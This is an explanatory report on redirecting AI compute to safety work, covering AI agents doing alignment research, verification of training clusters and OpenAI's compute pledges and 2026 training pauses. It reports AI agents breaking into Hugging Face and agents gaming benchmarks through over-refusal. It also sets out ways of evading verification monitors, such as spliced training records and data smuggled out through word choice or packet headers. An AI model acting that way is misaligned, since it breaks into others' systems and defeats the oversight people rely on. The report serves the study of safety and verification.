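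The training itself can be short. Chen and colleagues' best remedy for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the hypothetical model used 200 billion of its weights for each token, one pass through the examples would take about two GPU-hours of arithmetic, which the 200 GPUs could finish in under a minute.

RL takes much longer than this. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL for its most capable models, including training them to be honest about their actions and limitations. Beam's main RL campaign took about 7 million accelerator-hours. A safety campaign of that size would suit a redirected training cluster very well but use only about 3 percent of the 90-day total.

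### Alignment research by AI agents

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, which gives companies a more direct way to turn compute into experiments. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models, with little human help, to reduce faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias.

Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the harder problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had closed only 23 percent after seven days of tuning earlier methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system,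 the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Chen and colleagues' study, which Anthropic released in August 2026, covers ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request and the model complies
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, defined as making claims that a provided source doesn't support
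- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with between 2 and 7 billion weights. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, partly to make sure the agent wasn't training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model, a separate program scored it, and all five agents could see the result.

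The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.5 to 0.8 would close 60 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

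For comparison, 28 human researchers with AI safety experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The comparison favoured the agents because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary also compares the share of the deception gap closed by agents, 85 percent, with 20 percent for humans, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' methods. The agents' best method for deception performed only 20 percent better than the best human one.

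The experiments needed little hardware. At half an hour each, training all 1,601 methods the agents proposed would take about 800 H200-hours, or $5,500 at November's rental price, excluding scoring. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also tried using more compute. They did two runs that each lasted a week and used about 16,000 H100-hours, with 12 agents working on ten failures at once and eight H100s per agent. On a model with 32 billion weights, the agents reached 79 percent of their final score on the first day. On a model with 72 billion, they found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions was better. Some rejected methods scored much higher, mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests.

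More compute helps only if the agents have good tests to work towards. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap there but only 2 percent on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. To choose the study's benchmarks, the researchers had read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. A company with 100,000 spare GPUs could run many more agents, but it would also need people to find new problems and check the tests.

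The experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8 comes closest to frontier practice. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri, an automated audit in which one model tests another in a multi-turn conversation. The small difference probably makes Sonnet 5's method look better than it is, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, whereas Anthropic's production training has to address many other problems.

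### Compute, people, ideas or access

The measured projects would occupy a redirected cluster for surprisingly little time. The GPU-hours below come from different chips, so the comparison is rough.

| Work | GPU-hours | Time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, to early August | 3 million | 30 hours |
| Gemma Scope (estimate) | 44,000 | 26 minutes |
| Two week-long runs with 12 agents | 32,000 | 19 minutes |
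| Study of autoencoder benchmarks | 1,200 to 2,200 | About 1 minute |
| Transcoder study | 900 to 1,000 | About half a minute |
| Training the agents' 1,601 methods | 800 | About half a minute |

Together, they would use about 1.4 percent of the 90-day total. The list leaves out continuous monitoring, searches for very rare behaviour and re-running other clusters' work for a verifier, all of which could take much more compute.

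Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising directions than they have time to pursue. *Gemma Scope* instead argues that the compute needed to train sparse autoencoders limits how ambitious interpretability research can be.

Both can be right because researchers have very different amounts of hardware. A university group with eight H100s would need about seven and a half months to supply the 44,000 GPU-hours for Gemma Scope, while a frontier company could supply them in about an hour. A small part of a redirected cluster could therefore help outside researchers a great deal. Teams inside frontier companies can also run short of compute if the company assigns its GPUs elsewhere.

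Agents could relieve the shortage of people, but Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious objection that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could become confident in a model that is still unsafe. Adding compute would then produce more of the same errors.

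Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks, but reply that automation is comparatively safe when tests chosen in advance decide whether a method works. This is a good reason to use agents on known faults, but it doesn't apply to faults that nobody can yet measure. The title of their blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader than the paper's claim, which covers only "well-characterized" failures.

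The evidence on whether agents need human ideas is mixed. Wen and colleagues' agents improved faster when each started from a different research direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents human ideas, whether five agents shared one idea or each had a different one. The agents soon converged on similar methods anyway, and for sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used one published technique. All the agents could read a survey of human research, so the study tested only whether extra ideas helped with problems that people had already studied.

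Outside researchers are also limited by access, since they can't study a model like the early version of Opus 4.8 unless its developer agrees. Some opponents of an AI pause argue that alignment research would stall without stronger models to study, while other people doubt that it needs them. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which partly supports the opponents' argument. But the released Opus 4.8 still left 28 percent of the gap open on the Petri audit, so researchers have plenty to work on in existing models.

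### Whether safety compute also advances capabilities

Compute that a company moves to safety work may still help it build more capable models. Suppose it moves a share *x* of its research compute, and each hour of safety work advances capabilities *s* times as much as the hour it replaced. The company's capability effort then falls by:

*x* × (1 − *s*)

If the company moves 20 percent and *s* is 0.5, the effort falls by 10 percent. If *s* is above 1, redirecting compute speeds up capability research.

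RL for honesty overlaps with capability work. OpenAI's alignment techniques include better reward models, which score attempts during RL, and training that discourages models from exploiting weak graders. A developer that cared only about capabilities would want these too, because a model that learns to fool its grader isn't learning to do the task. Customers also prefer a coding agent that admits when it hasn't finished.

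Chen and colleagues' results suggest that narrower safety training can instead reduce capabilities. All ten reported methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The remedy for reward hacking also lowered school mathematics scores by 10 points. None of these drops failed the study's capability check, which reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's claim that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. For honesty training, *s* probably depends on whether the company is correcting one fault or improving the reward models it uses for everything.

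Work on agents that do research overlaps much more with capability work. Chen and colleagues' system searches the literature, proposes training methods and keeps the ones that score best. Its code is public, and a company could use it to make models more capable by replacing the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to obtain. The methods their agents found for reducing sycophancy or privacy violations are less useful for other purposes. To limit the overlap, a company could count the agents' safety experiments as safety compute, but not the work of making the agents better researchers.

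Monitoring and incident investigations add little directly to a model's abilities, but they can speed up capability research by letting a company continue work it would otherwise have to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI let some research workloads resume once they met its new security controls.

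## Using compute to check what other clusters have run

Verification could use more compute than any of the safety projects measured so far, because a rival or a government may want to check each new training cluster. The best-developed method is to repeat a small, random part of a cluster's work and see whether the results match. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed this as a way for governments to enforce limits on large training runs. It built on proof-of-learning, a technique Jia and colleagues published in 2021. Baker and colleagues later developed a fuller scheme, as did Scher and Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

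Researchers call the cluster's operator the prover and the party that checks its claims the verifier. The prover might be an AI company, and the verifier might be a foreign government that has agreed to limit its own companies' training in return.

### The procedure step by step

1. The prover keeps a record of what its chips do. For a training run, the record contains the code, the data, the random numbers used and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. The prover gives the verifier a hash of each item. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but stops matching if anyone changes them.
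2. The verifier picks segments of the record at random. In training, a segment is the work between two neighbouring checkpoints. In inference, it can be a batch of requests. The prover has already handed over the hashes, so it can't correct the chosen segments.
3. The prover sends the data for those segments to a mutually trusted cluster, one that both sides accept as neither leaking secrets nor faking results. This cluster loads the first checkpoint and repeats the work.
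4. The cluster compares its result with the prover's next checkpoint and reports only whether the two agree within a set tolerance.
5. The verifier adds up the chip-hours that the confirmed work must have taken and subtracts them from the total available. If too few remain for a forbidden training run, the prover can't have carried one out on those chips.

Shavit's version also relies on the prover's chips, whose built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors would later ask the prover to show which declared training run had produced it. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large secret cluster.

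### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a record's segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the record has 10,000 equal segments, those checks take 3 percent of the original compute.

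| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of a 10,000-segment record | Share of a 1-million-segment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30% | 0.3% |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed when the sample is a large part of the record. If 0.1 percent of 10,000 segments were misreported, about 2,600 checks would be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate that 3,200 checks would find misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence.

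The 100,000-GPU cluster from the earlier examples provides 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If the record of that work were divided into 10,000 segments, each would cover about 13 minutes and 21,600 GPU-hours. Checking 300 segments would take about 6.5 million GPU-hours, more than twice the compute OpenAI had used on the Hugging Face investigation by early August. At November's H100 rental price, this would cost about $19 million.

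Shorter segments leave less work to repeat but require more checkpoints. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks would cost only $1.9 million. But the prover would have to save the model every 78 seconds, and at 16 bytes per weight, the checkpoints for a model with 1 trillion weights would fill 1.6 million terabytes instead of 160,000. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use for hard drives, €500 for 28 terabytes, the extra storage would cost about €26 million, which is more than the saving on compute. The prover could reuse the drives for the next 90 days, though.

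All of this assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would catch a prover with 1 percent false segments 78 percent of the time. Honest segments could also fail the comparison by accident. If one in 1,000 did, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to repeat a failed check.

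### What re-running misses

Random checks cover only the work the prover put in its record. Suppose a company uses 20,000 of its 100,000 GPUs for forbidden training and leaves that work out. Everything it declared is true, so the verifier could re-run the entire record and find nothing wrong. Adding up chip-hours can expose the missing work if the verifier knows the 20,000 GPUs exist. If the company keeps them in a secret building, the verifier has to find them by other means, such as tracking chip sales, talking to whistleblowers or using intelligence agencies.

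A prover might also construct a false record that passes the checks. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the prover joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as a single run. Only the segment with the join would fail a re-run, and re-running 300 of 10,000 segments would have a 3 percent chance of finding it. The verifier therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

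Dishonest training code is harder to deal with. The code might ignore the training data and copy in weights that the prover prepared earlier. A re-run would copy in the same weights and match perfectly. To prevent this, the verifier can examine the code or recalculate the weight updates with its own program. It can also require the starting weights and data order to be random in a way that the prover couldn't control, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on.

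A random data order is hard to impose on RL because the model generates its training data as it goes. That leaves a large gap, since Beam's main RL campaign used more than twice as many accelerator-hours as its pretraining. Baker and colleagues suggest examining how the prover generated the data. They acknowledge that experiments on defences against false training records have been limited and that new attacks may emerge.

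Even a completely accurate record doesn't show that the work was safe, so the verifier may still want to evaluate the model's behaviour. It could use the mutually trusted cluster for that too.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work that a cluster could have done with the work that the prover has shown it did. In the simplest version, the verifier counts the operations in the confirmed workloads and estimates how long they took:

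chip-hours accounted for = confirmed operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here means model FLOPs utilisation, the measure used in the xAI memo. At 40 percent, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the prover declares 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days, and the re-runs confirm the record, those operations account for about 204 million of the 216 million GPU-hours.

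The remaining 12 million H100-hours are only 6 percent of the total, but they could be enough for a substantial training run. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million chip-hours on newer chips. If those chips are two and a half times as fast as an H100, the same run would take about 8 million H100-hours, well under the 12 million remaining.

This result depends heavily on the estimate of utilisation. If the prover's engineers actually reached 50 percent, they finished the declared work in 163 million GPU-hours and had 53 million left for other work, while the verifier believed they had 12 million. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilisation. But an honest prover that reached only 40 percent would then appear to have 53 million unexplained hours. They suggest the verifier help such a prover improve its software, perhaps for a fee, since more efficient software would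 save the prover money.

As a separate check, a power meter on each server can show how hard the chips were working, although the electricity used per operation depends on temperature, clock speed and the kind of calculation. Training software also repeats some calculations because that can be quicker than fetching stored results, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs. Alternatively, the verifier could run the declared workload on similar chips and compare the pattern of power use over time. Nobody knows how easily a prover could finish the declared work in fewer hours while preserving that pattern.

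Provers can also exaggerate their declared work, for example by listing the same job twice or including calculations in the code that their chips never performed. The verifier can search for duplicates and unused calculations, but Baker and colleagues expect unused calculations to be especially difficult to find. They conclude that measuring chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared compute. Such agreements would weaken if better training methods let companies build dangerous models with less compute.

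### Why honest runs can differ

Two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different answers because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order the results arrive, so the order can change from one run to the next.

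In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. Starting each re-run from the prover's own checkpoint limits this growth to a single segment. The verifier needs a tolerance wide enough to accept an honest record despite rounding differences, but narrow enough to reject a false one. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments by Choi and colleagues in which the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, though the experiments covered only some kinds of training.

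Inference is easier to reproduce exactly. The prover can record the random numbers the model uses to choose words. It can also record which requests the cluster processed together, because in some mixture-of-experts models the other requests in a batch affect which expert handles a token. Rounding differences disappear if the model uses whole-number arithmetic, or if the software always adds numbers in the same order. Google's TPUs have long been predictable in this respect, and Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure.

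GPU software has also become better at making calculations reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 to make its V4 model's calculations reproducible, supposedly with little loss of speed. Exact agreement between prover and verifier would remove the need for a tolerance, but it usually requires both to use the same type of chip, low-level software and batches.

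### How large a verification cluster must be

To check 3 percent of the work done on 100,000 GPUs, a verification cluster needs about 3,000 GPUs of the same type. Security measures and reproducible software would slow the cluster down. If they halved its speed, it would need about 6,000 GPUs.

The GPUs can work in separate groups. A group of 200 H100s, roughly enough for the model with 1 trillion weights, would take four and a half days to repeat one segment, and 15 such groups could repeat 300 segments in 90 days. Each group needs a fast internal network but hardly any connection to the others. However, splitting the work among 200 GPUs instead of 100,000 changes the order of the additions, so the software has to reproduce the original order or the verifier has to accept a wider tolerance.

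The compute needed for checking also depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch:

checking compute ≈ 3 × *C* × *s* / *V*

*C* is the total number of chip-hours in the record, *s* is the number in one segment, and *V* is the number the smallest forbidden run would take. In the example, *V* is 2.16 million GPU-hours, or 1 percent of the record. Ten clusters of the same size would raise *C* tenfold, and the verifier would need about 30,000 GPUs. If better training methods halved *V*, the verifier's work would double.

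By this estimate, a redirected cluster of 100,000 GPUs could check 33 others of its own size. An agreement that covered only two or three such clusters would need far less compute than that. Sampling reduces the compute that verification needs, which also limits how much redirected compute it can use.

### Whether the chips must match

A verifier can repeat the prover's work most closely by using the same type of chip. But a hidden flaw in the chip's design (a backdoor) could then falsify the re-run as well. Using a different type of chip reduces that risk, but it requires the prover to convert its code and makes rounding differences larger.

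Baker and colleagues also consider imitating the prover's chips in software. An expert they interviewed warned that this would take on the order of 10,000 times as much computing, so imitating a single 21,600 GPU-hour segment would use roughly as many chip-hours as the entire 90-day record. This method could still be useful for checking a few individual calculations.

The verifier could do most of the re-running on matching chips and repeat some of it on chips from another supplier. It could also use the matching chips with processors and network equipment it trusts. A backdoor would then have to produce answers close to the correct ones to avoid detection, which would greatly limit cheating.

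### Trusting a former training cluster

Technically, a former training cluster could do this work very well. It probably has the same chips as the clusters it would check, enough memory for frontier models, and faster networks than the work requires. The difficulty is trusting it, because its previous owner may have an interest in the result.

If a company checked its own training on its own spare cluster, the verifier would have reason to suspect the company of faking the matches. Using a rival's cluster would require the prover to give its code and weights to a competitor. Scher and Thiergart expect that, in some situations where countries would need verification, this information would be among the most sensitive a government has. Changing the cluster's owner wouldn't be enough to rule out tampering, since somebody could have altered the machines before the sale.

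The chips also contain firmware, the software that starts and controls them. Owners can update some of it, but manufacturers often fix part of it permanently in the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer as well as its former owner. This is a particular problem if the United States and China want to check each other's clusters, because each may suspect companies in the other's supply chain.

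### Building new clusters

The two sides could instead build a new cluster for the purpose. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, so that it can trust the results, while the prover controls the room around them to keep its secrets from leaving. The prover would block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit what information the cluster sends. If each of 300 checks produced only a yes or a no, the verifier would receive 300 bits, compared with the 8 trillion bits in a 1-terabyte model.

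The 3,000 accelerators for such a cluster would cost $90 million at the $30,000 each assumed earlier, not counting the servers, network and building. That is fairly cheap compared with the $637 million that renting out the 100,000 GPUs being checked would bring in over 90 days at November's prices. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to convert an old cluster, although a shortage of new chips could make old ones attractive.

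Making the new chips trustworthy is harder than buying them. Inspectors can check whether a chip matches its published design by removing and scanning its layers one at a time, but this destroys the chip. They then have to confirm that the design contains no backdoor. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and recommend starting work on it early.

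### Securing old clusters

Securing an old cluster would involve many of the same inspections, but its history would be an added problem. The new operators would need only part of the cluster, such as 375 servers with eight GPUs each. They could move these servers to a guarded building, replace the CPUs and network cards with trusted ones, and reinstall firmware where possible.

If somebody had tampered with 1 percent of the GPUs, destroying and scanning about 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million. The verifier could also assign segments to GPUs at random, which would make it hard to use a few altered GPUs to hide a particular lie.

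If the designer put a backdoor in every chip, comparing the chips with one another wouldn't reveal it. Old clusters are therefore most suitable when both sides trust the chipmaker and distrust only each other, as two American AI companies might. Reusing old chips saves little of the difficult work between hostile governments.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would let the verifier use chips without taking control of them. Chips with this feature, including recent Nvidia GPUs, can run approved code on protected data and sign a certificate of what they ran. The prover could use this feature on its existing cluster, either to produce certificates for its ordinary work or to run the verifier's tests without revealing its weights. Developers have already released a limited open-source version of such certificates.

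The certificate is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret inside the chip. A prover that extracts the key can forge certificates for work that never happened, and it has years to try because the chip is in its own building. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs lack a separate module devoted only to security, a feature that many of the experts they interviewed recommended.

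In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, though they said existing ones might prove good enough. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, if the chips proved insecure, would cost $120 billion. Confidential computing might already be adequate for a regulator checking a company that has much to lose from being caught, but a government with its own chip experts is much harder to guard against.

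### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

To avoid some of these trust problems, Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateways would record a hash of all the data that passes through, so the verifier would no longer have to rely on the prover to choose what goes into the record.

The gateway first removes places where the prover could hide messages. Each packet has a header with numbers that the sender can partly choose. One port number, for instance, can hide about 15 bits. The gateway overwrites these numbers with random ones. To generate them, the prover and verifier each commit to a secret number, then reveal it, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could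 carry a message too.

A processor supplied by the verifier then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives the prover a copy, so the prover can check that only hashes are leaving. The verifier has similar splitters for checking the prover's equipment, so each side has to trust only its own processors.

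The prover stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover sends the matching inputs and outputs to a separate verification cluster. If repeating the work produces the same hashes, the verifier accepts that part of the record.

The verifier could work out the contents of a very short message from its hash by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could identify a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

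Nobody has built the gateway, so the reported costs and speeds are estimates. For 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the prover would have to store about 1.26 million terabytes a year, and the hashes would take up another 200,000 terabytes. The hard drives for the prover's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. These figures assume very wasteful storage, and better methods could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

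It is less certain that the filter would be fast enough. The same cluster would send out about 320 gigabits a second, while Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled only 0.039. They point out that other engineers have built similar filters for 100-gigabit connections, so several filters running in parallel should keep up. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

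The design also leaves a way to smuggle data out. If re-running tolerates small rounding differences, a prover can hide information in its choice between words that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token, based on a study by Rinberg and colleagues. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Exactly reproducible inference would close most of the rounding leak, so it is as important to this design as the gateway.

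The largest gap in re-running is that it can't check work the prover never declared. If the gateway worked, it would partly fill this gap. A company could still train a forbidden model inside the data centre, but it would struggle to get the model out. If it used the model to answer customers, the answers would fail the re-run. The verifier would still need to account for chip-hours, because the company could use the model to produce something small but valuable, such as a short description of a better training method.

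The estimates also cover clusters used mainly to answer customers' requests. Beam's RL campaign exchanged data with environments on more than 20 other clusters, and the verifier would have to cover those links too. The building would also have to block hidden radio signals and messages sent through the power lines.

Equipment similar to the gateway might make it easier to build a verification cluster from old training hardware, though the gateway doesn't replace that cluster. Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing network taps around the machines that repeat the prover's work, so that the verifier can use the same chips as the prover without trusting them. The chips would then have no easy way to send secrets out or receive the expected answers from the prover. A few hundred servers from a former training cluster might be enough for a first test, and nobody would have to prove beforehand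 that every chip is free of backdoors.

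## What AI companies have promised and done with their compute

A first test of verification needs a few hundred servers, a tiny part of what a frontier company runs. OpenAI once promised far more compute than that to safety research, and in 2026 it twice stopped some of its training. These episodes give some idea of whether owners move their compute, though companies rarely give figures for what they did.

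### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

The best breakdown of a frontier company's compute by purpose covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, based it on press reports of documents OpenAI had shared with investors that September. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It also estimated the compute used in the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released.

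| Purpose | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Epoch AI explained in a later analysis that the largest row includes experiments at different scales, basic research and the production of synthetic training data. That row probably also includes any compute for safety research, but the breakdown doesn't list it separately.

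These figures are approximate. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year and probably left out the inference Microsoft ran on OpenAI's models for its own products. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, research and development would rise from 74 to 77 percent of the total. The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion.

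A pause limited to final training runs would therefore have freed only about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute over the year. It would have freed a larger share while a run was under way, because a final run uses many chips at once. At $2 per GPU-hour, the year's $6.8 billion would have rented an average of about 390,000 H100s, so GPT-4.5 would have used between 10 and 26 percent of them while it was training. A pause in all capability research would have freed far more, but it would also have stopped thousands of small experiments that outsiders can't easily tell apart from safety work.

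Inference has probably grown since then. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion, and research and development would be a little over half of it. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI puts training at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion, or 60 and 40 percent of the two combined. It took the training figure from reporting by The Information and calculated the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue and gross margin, so the inference figure could include costs other than compute.

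### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that aimed to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

That wording limits the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the announcement spread that compute over four years. People soon repeated the promise more loosely. In an opinion article from the same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira wrote that the company would dedicate 20 percent of "its compute resources" to the team.

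The two versions differ greatly for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI had secured $5 billion of compute by July 2023, an invented figure. A fifth of that is $1 billion, or $250 million a year over four years. That would be 3.7 percent of the company's compute spending in 2024 and 0.5 percent of the $50 billion planned for 2026. Under the looser version, OpenAI would have to spend $10 billion on safety research in 2026, 40 times as much.

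The team appears not to have received even the smaller amount. Leike left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that its allocation had never come close to 20 percent. These people had mostly worked on one side of the dispute. Less than a year of the four had passed when OpenAI dissolved the team, so it could in principle have planned to deliver most of the compute later.

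OpenAI answered by describing the pledge differently. In the summer of 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI also told US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Under the new version, more kinds of work count as safety, and the pledge is no longer limited to compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not say in either reply how many GPU-hours the Superalignment team had received.

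An April 2026 New Yorker article reportedly gave a more precise figure, putting the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on old hardware. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the article as an 18,000-word history of OpenAI that bears on whether people can trust Altman. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all OpenAI's compute or only of what the company had secured by the date of the pledge.

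Even 1 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending would be $68 million, which would buy 34 million H100-hours at $2 each, enough for more than 700 projects the size of Gemma Scope. Old hardware would be good enough for many of those projects, but it would seriously handicap a team that needed to train or closely study the newest models, which was much of what the Superalignment team had set out to do.

The broader version of the pledge would also be easier to meet without more alignment research. In the earlier example, monitoring alone added 6 percent to a company's compute. If security testing and moderating customers' requests counted too, the company could get much of the way to 20 percent while its alignment researchers still had to wait for GPUs.

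### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on models it intended to release. *Path to Astra* describes the pause as covering "certain frontier training", including some of the training for Astra. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, but OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August.

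This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The choice wasn't entirely free, because the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't under legal pressure to act, though. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

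OpenAI has not disclosed how many accelerators the pause freed. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the paused work would have needed 100,000 GPUs, pausing it for two weeks would have freed 33.6 million GPU-hours. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident, conducted over roughly the same weeks, had used 3 million GPU-hours by early August, or 9 percent of that. It is the only sizeable piece of safety work from this period for which OpenAI has given GPU-hours, and nobody has shown that it ran on the accelerators the pause freed.

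The evidence that OpenAI moved staff is better than the evidence that it moved chips. OpenAI said that raising its security standards had taken "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath's statement that OpenAI had "shifted resources towards safety" could refer to staff, chips or both.

The disruption lasted longer than the two weeks. Around 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for secured environments. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying at the time that "we are very far from everything running back to normal".

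### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

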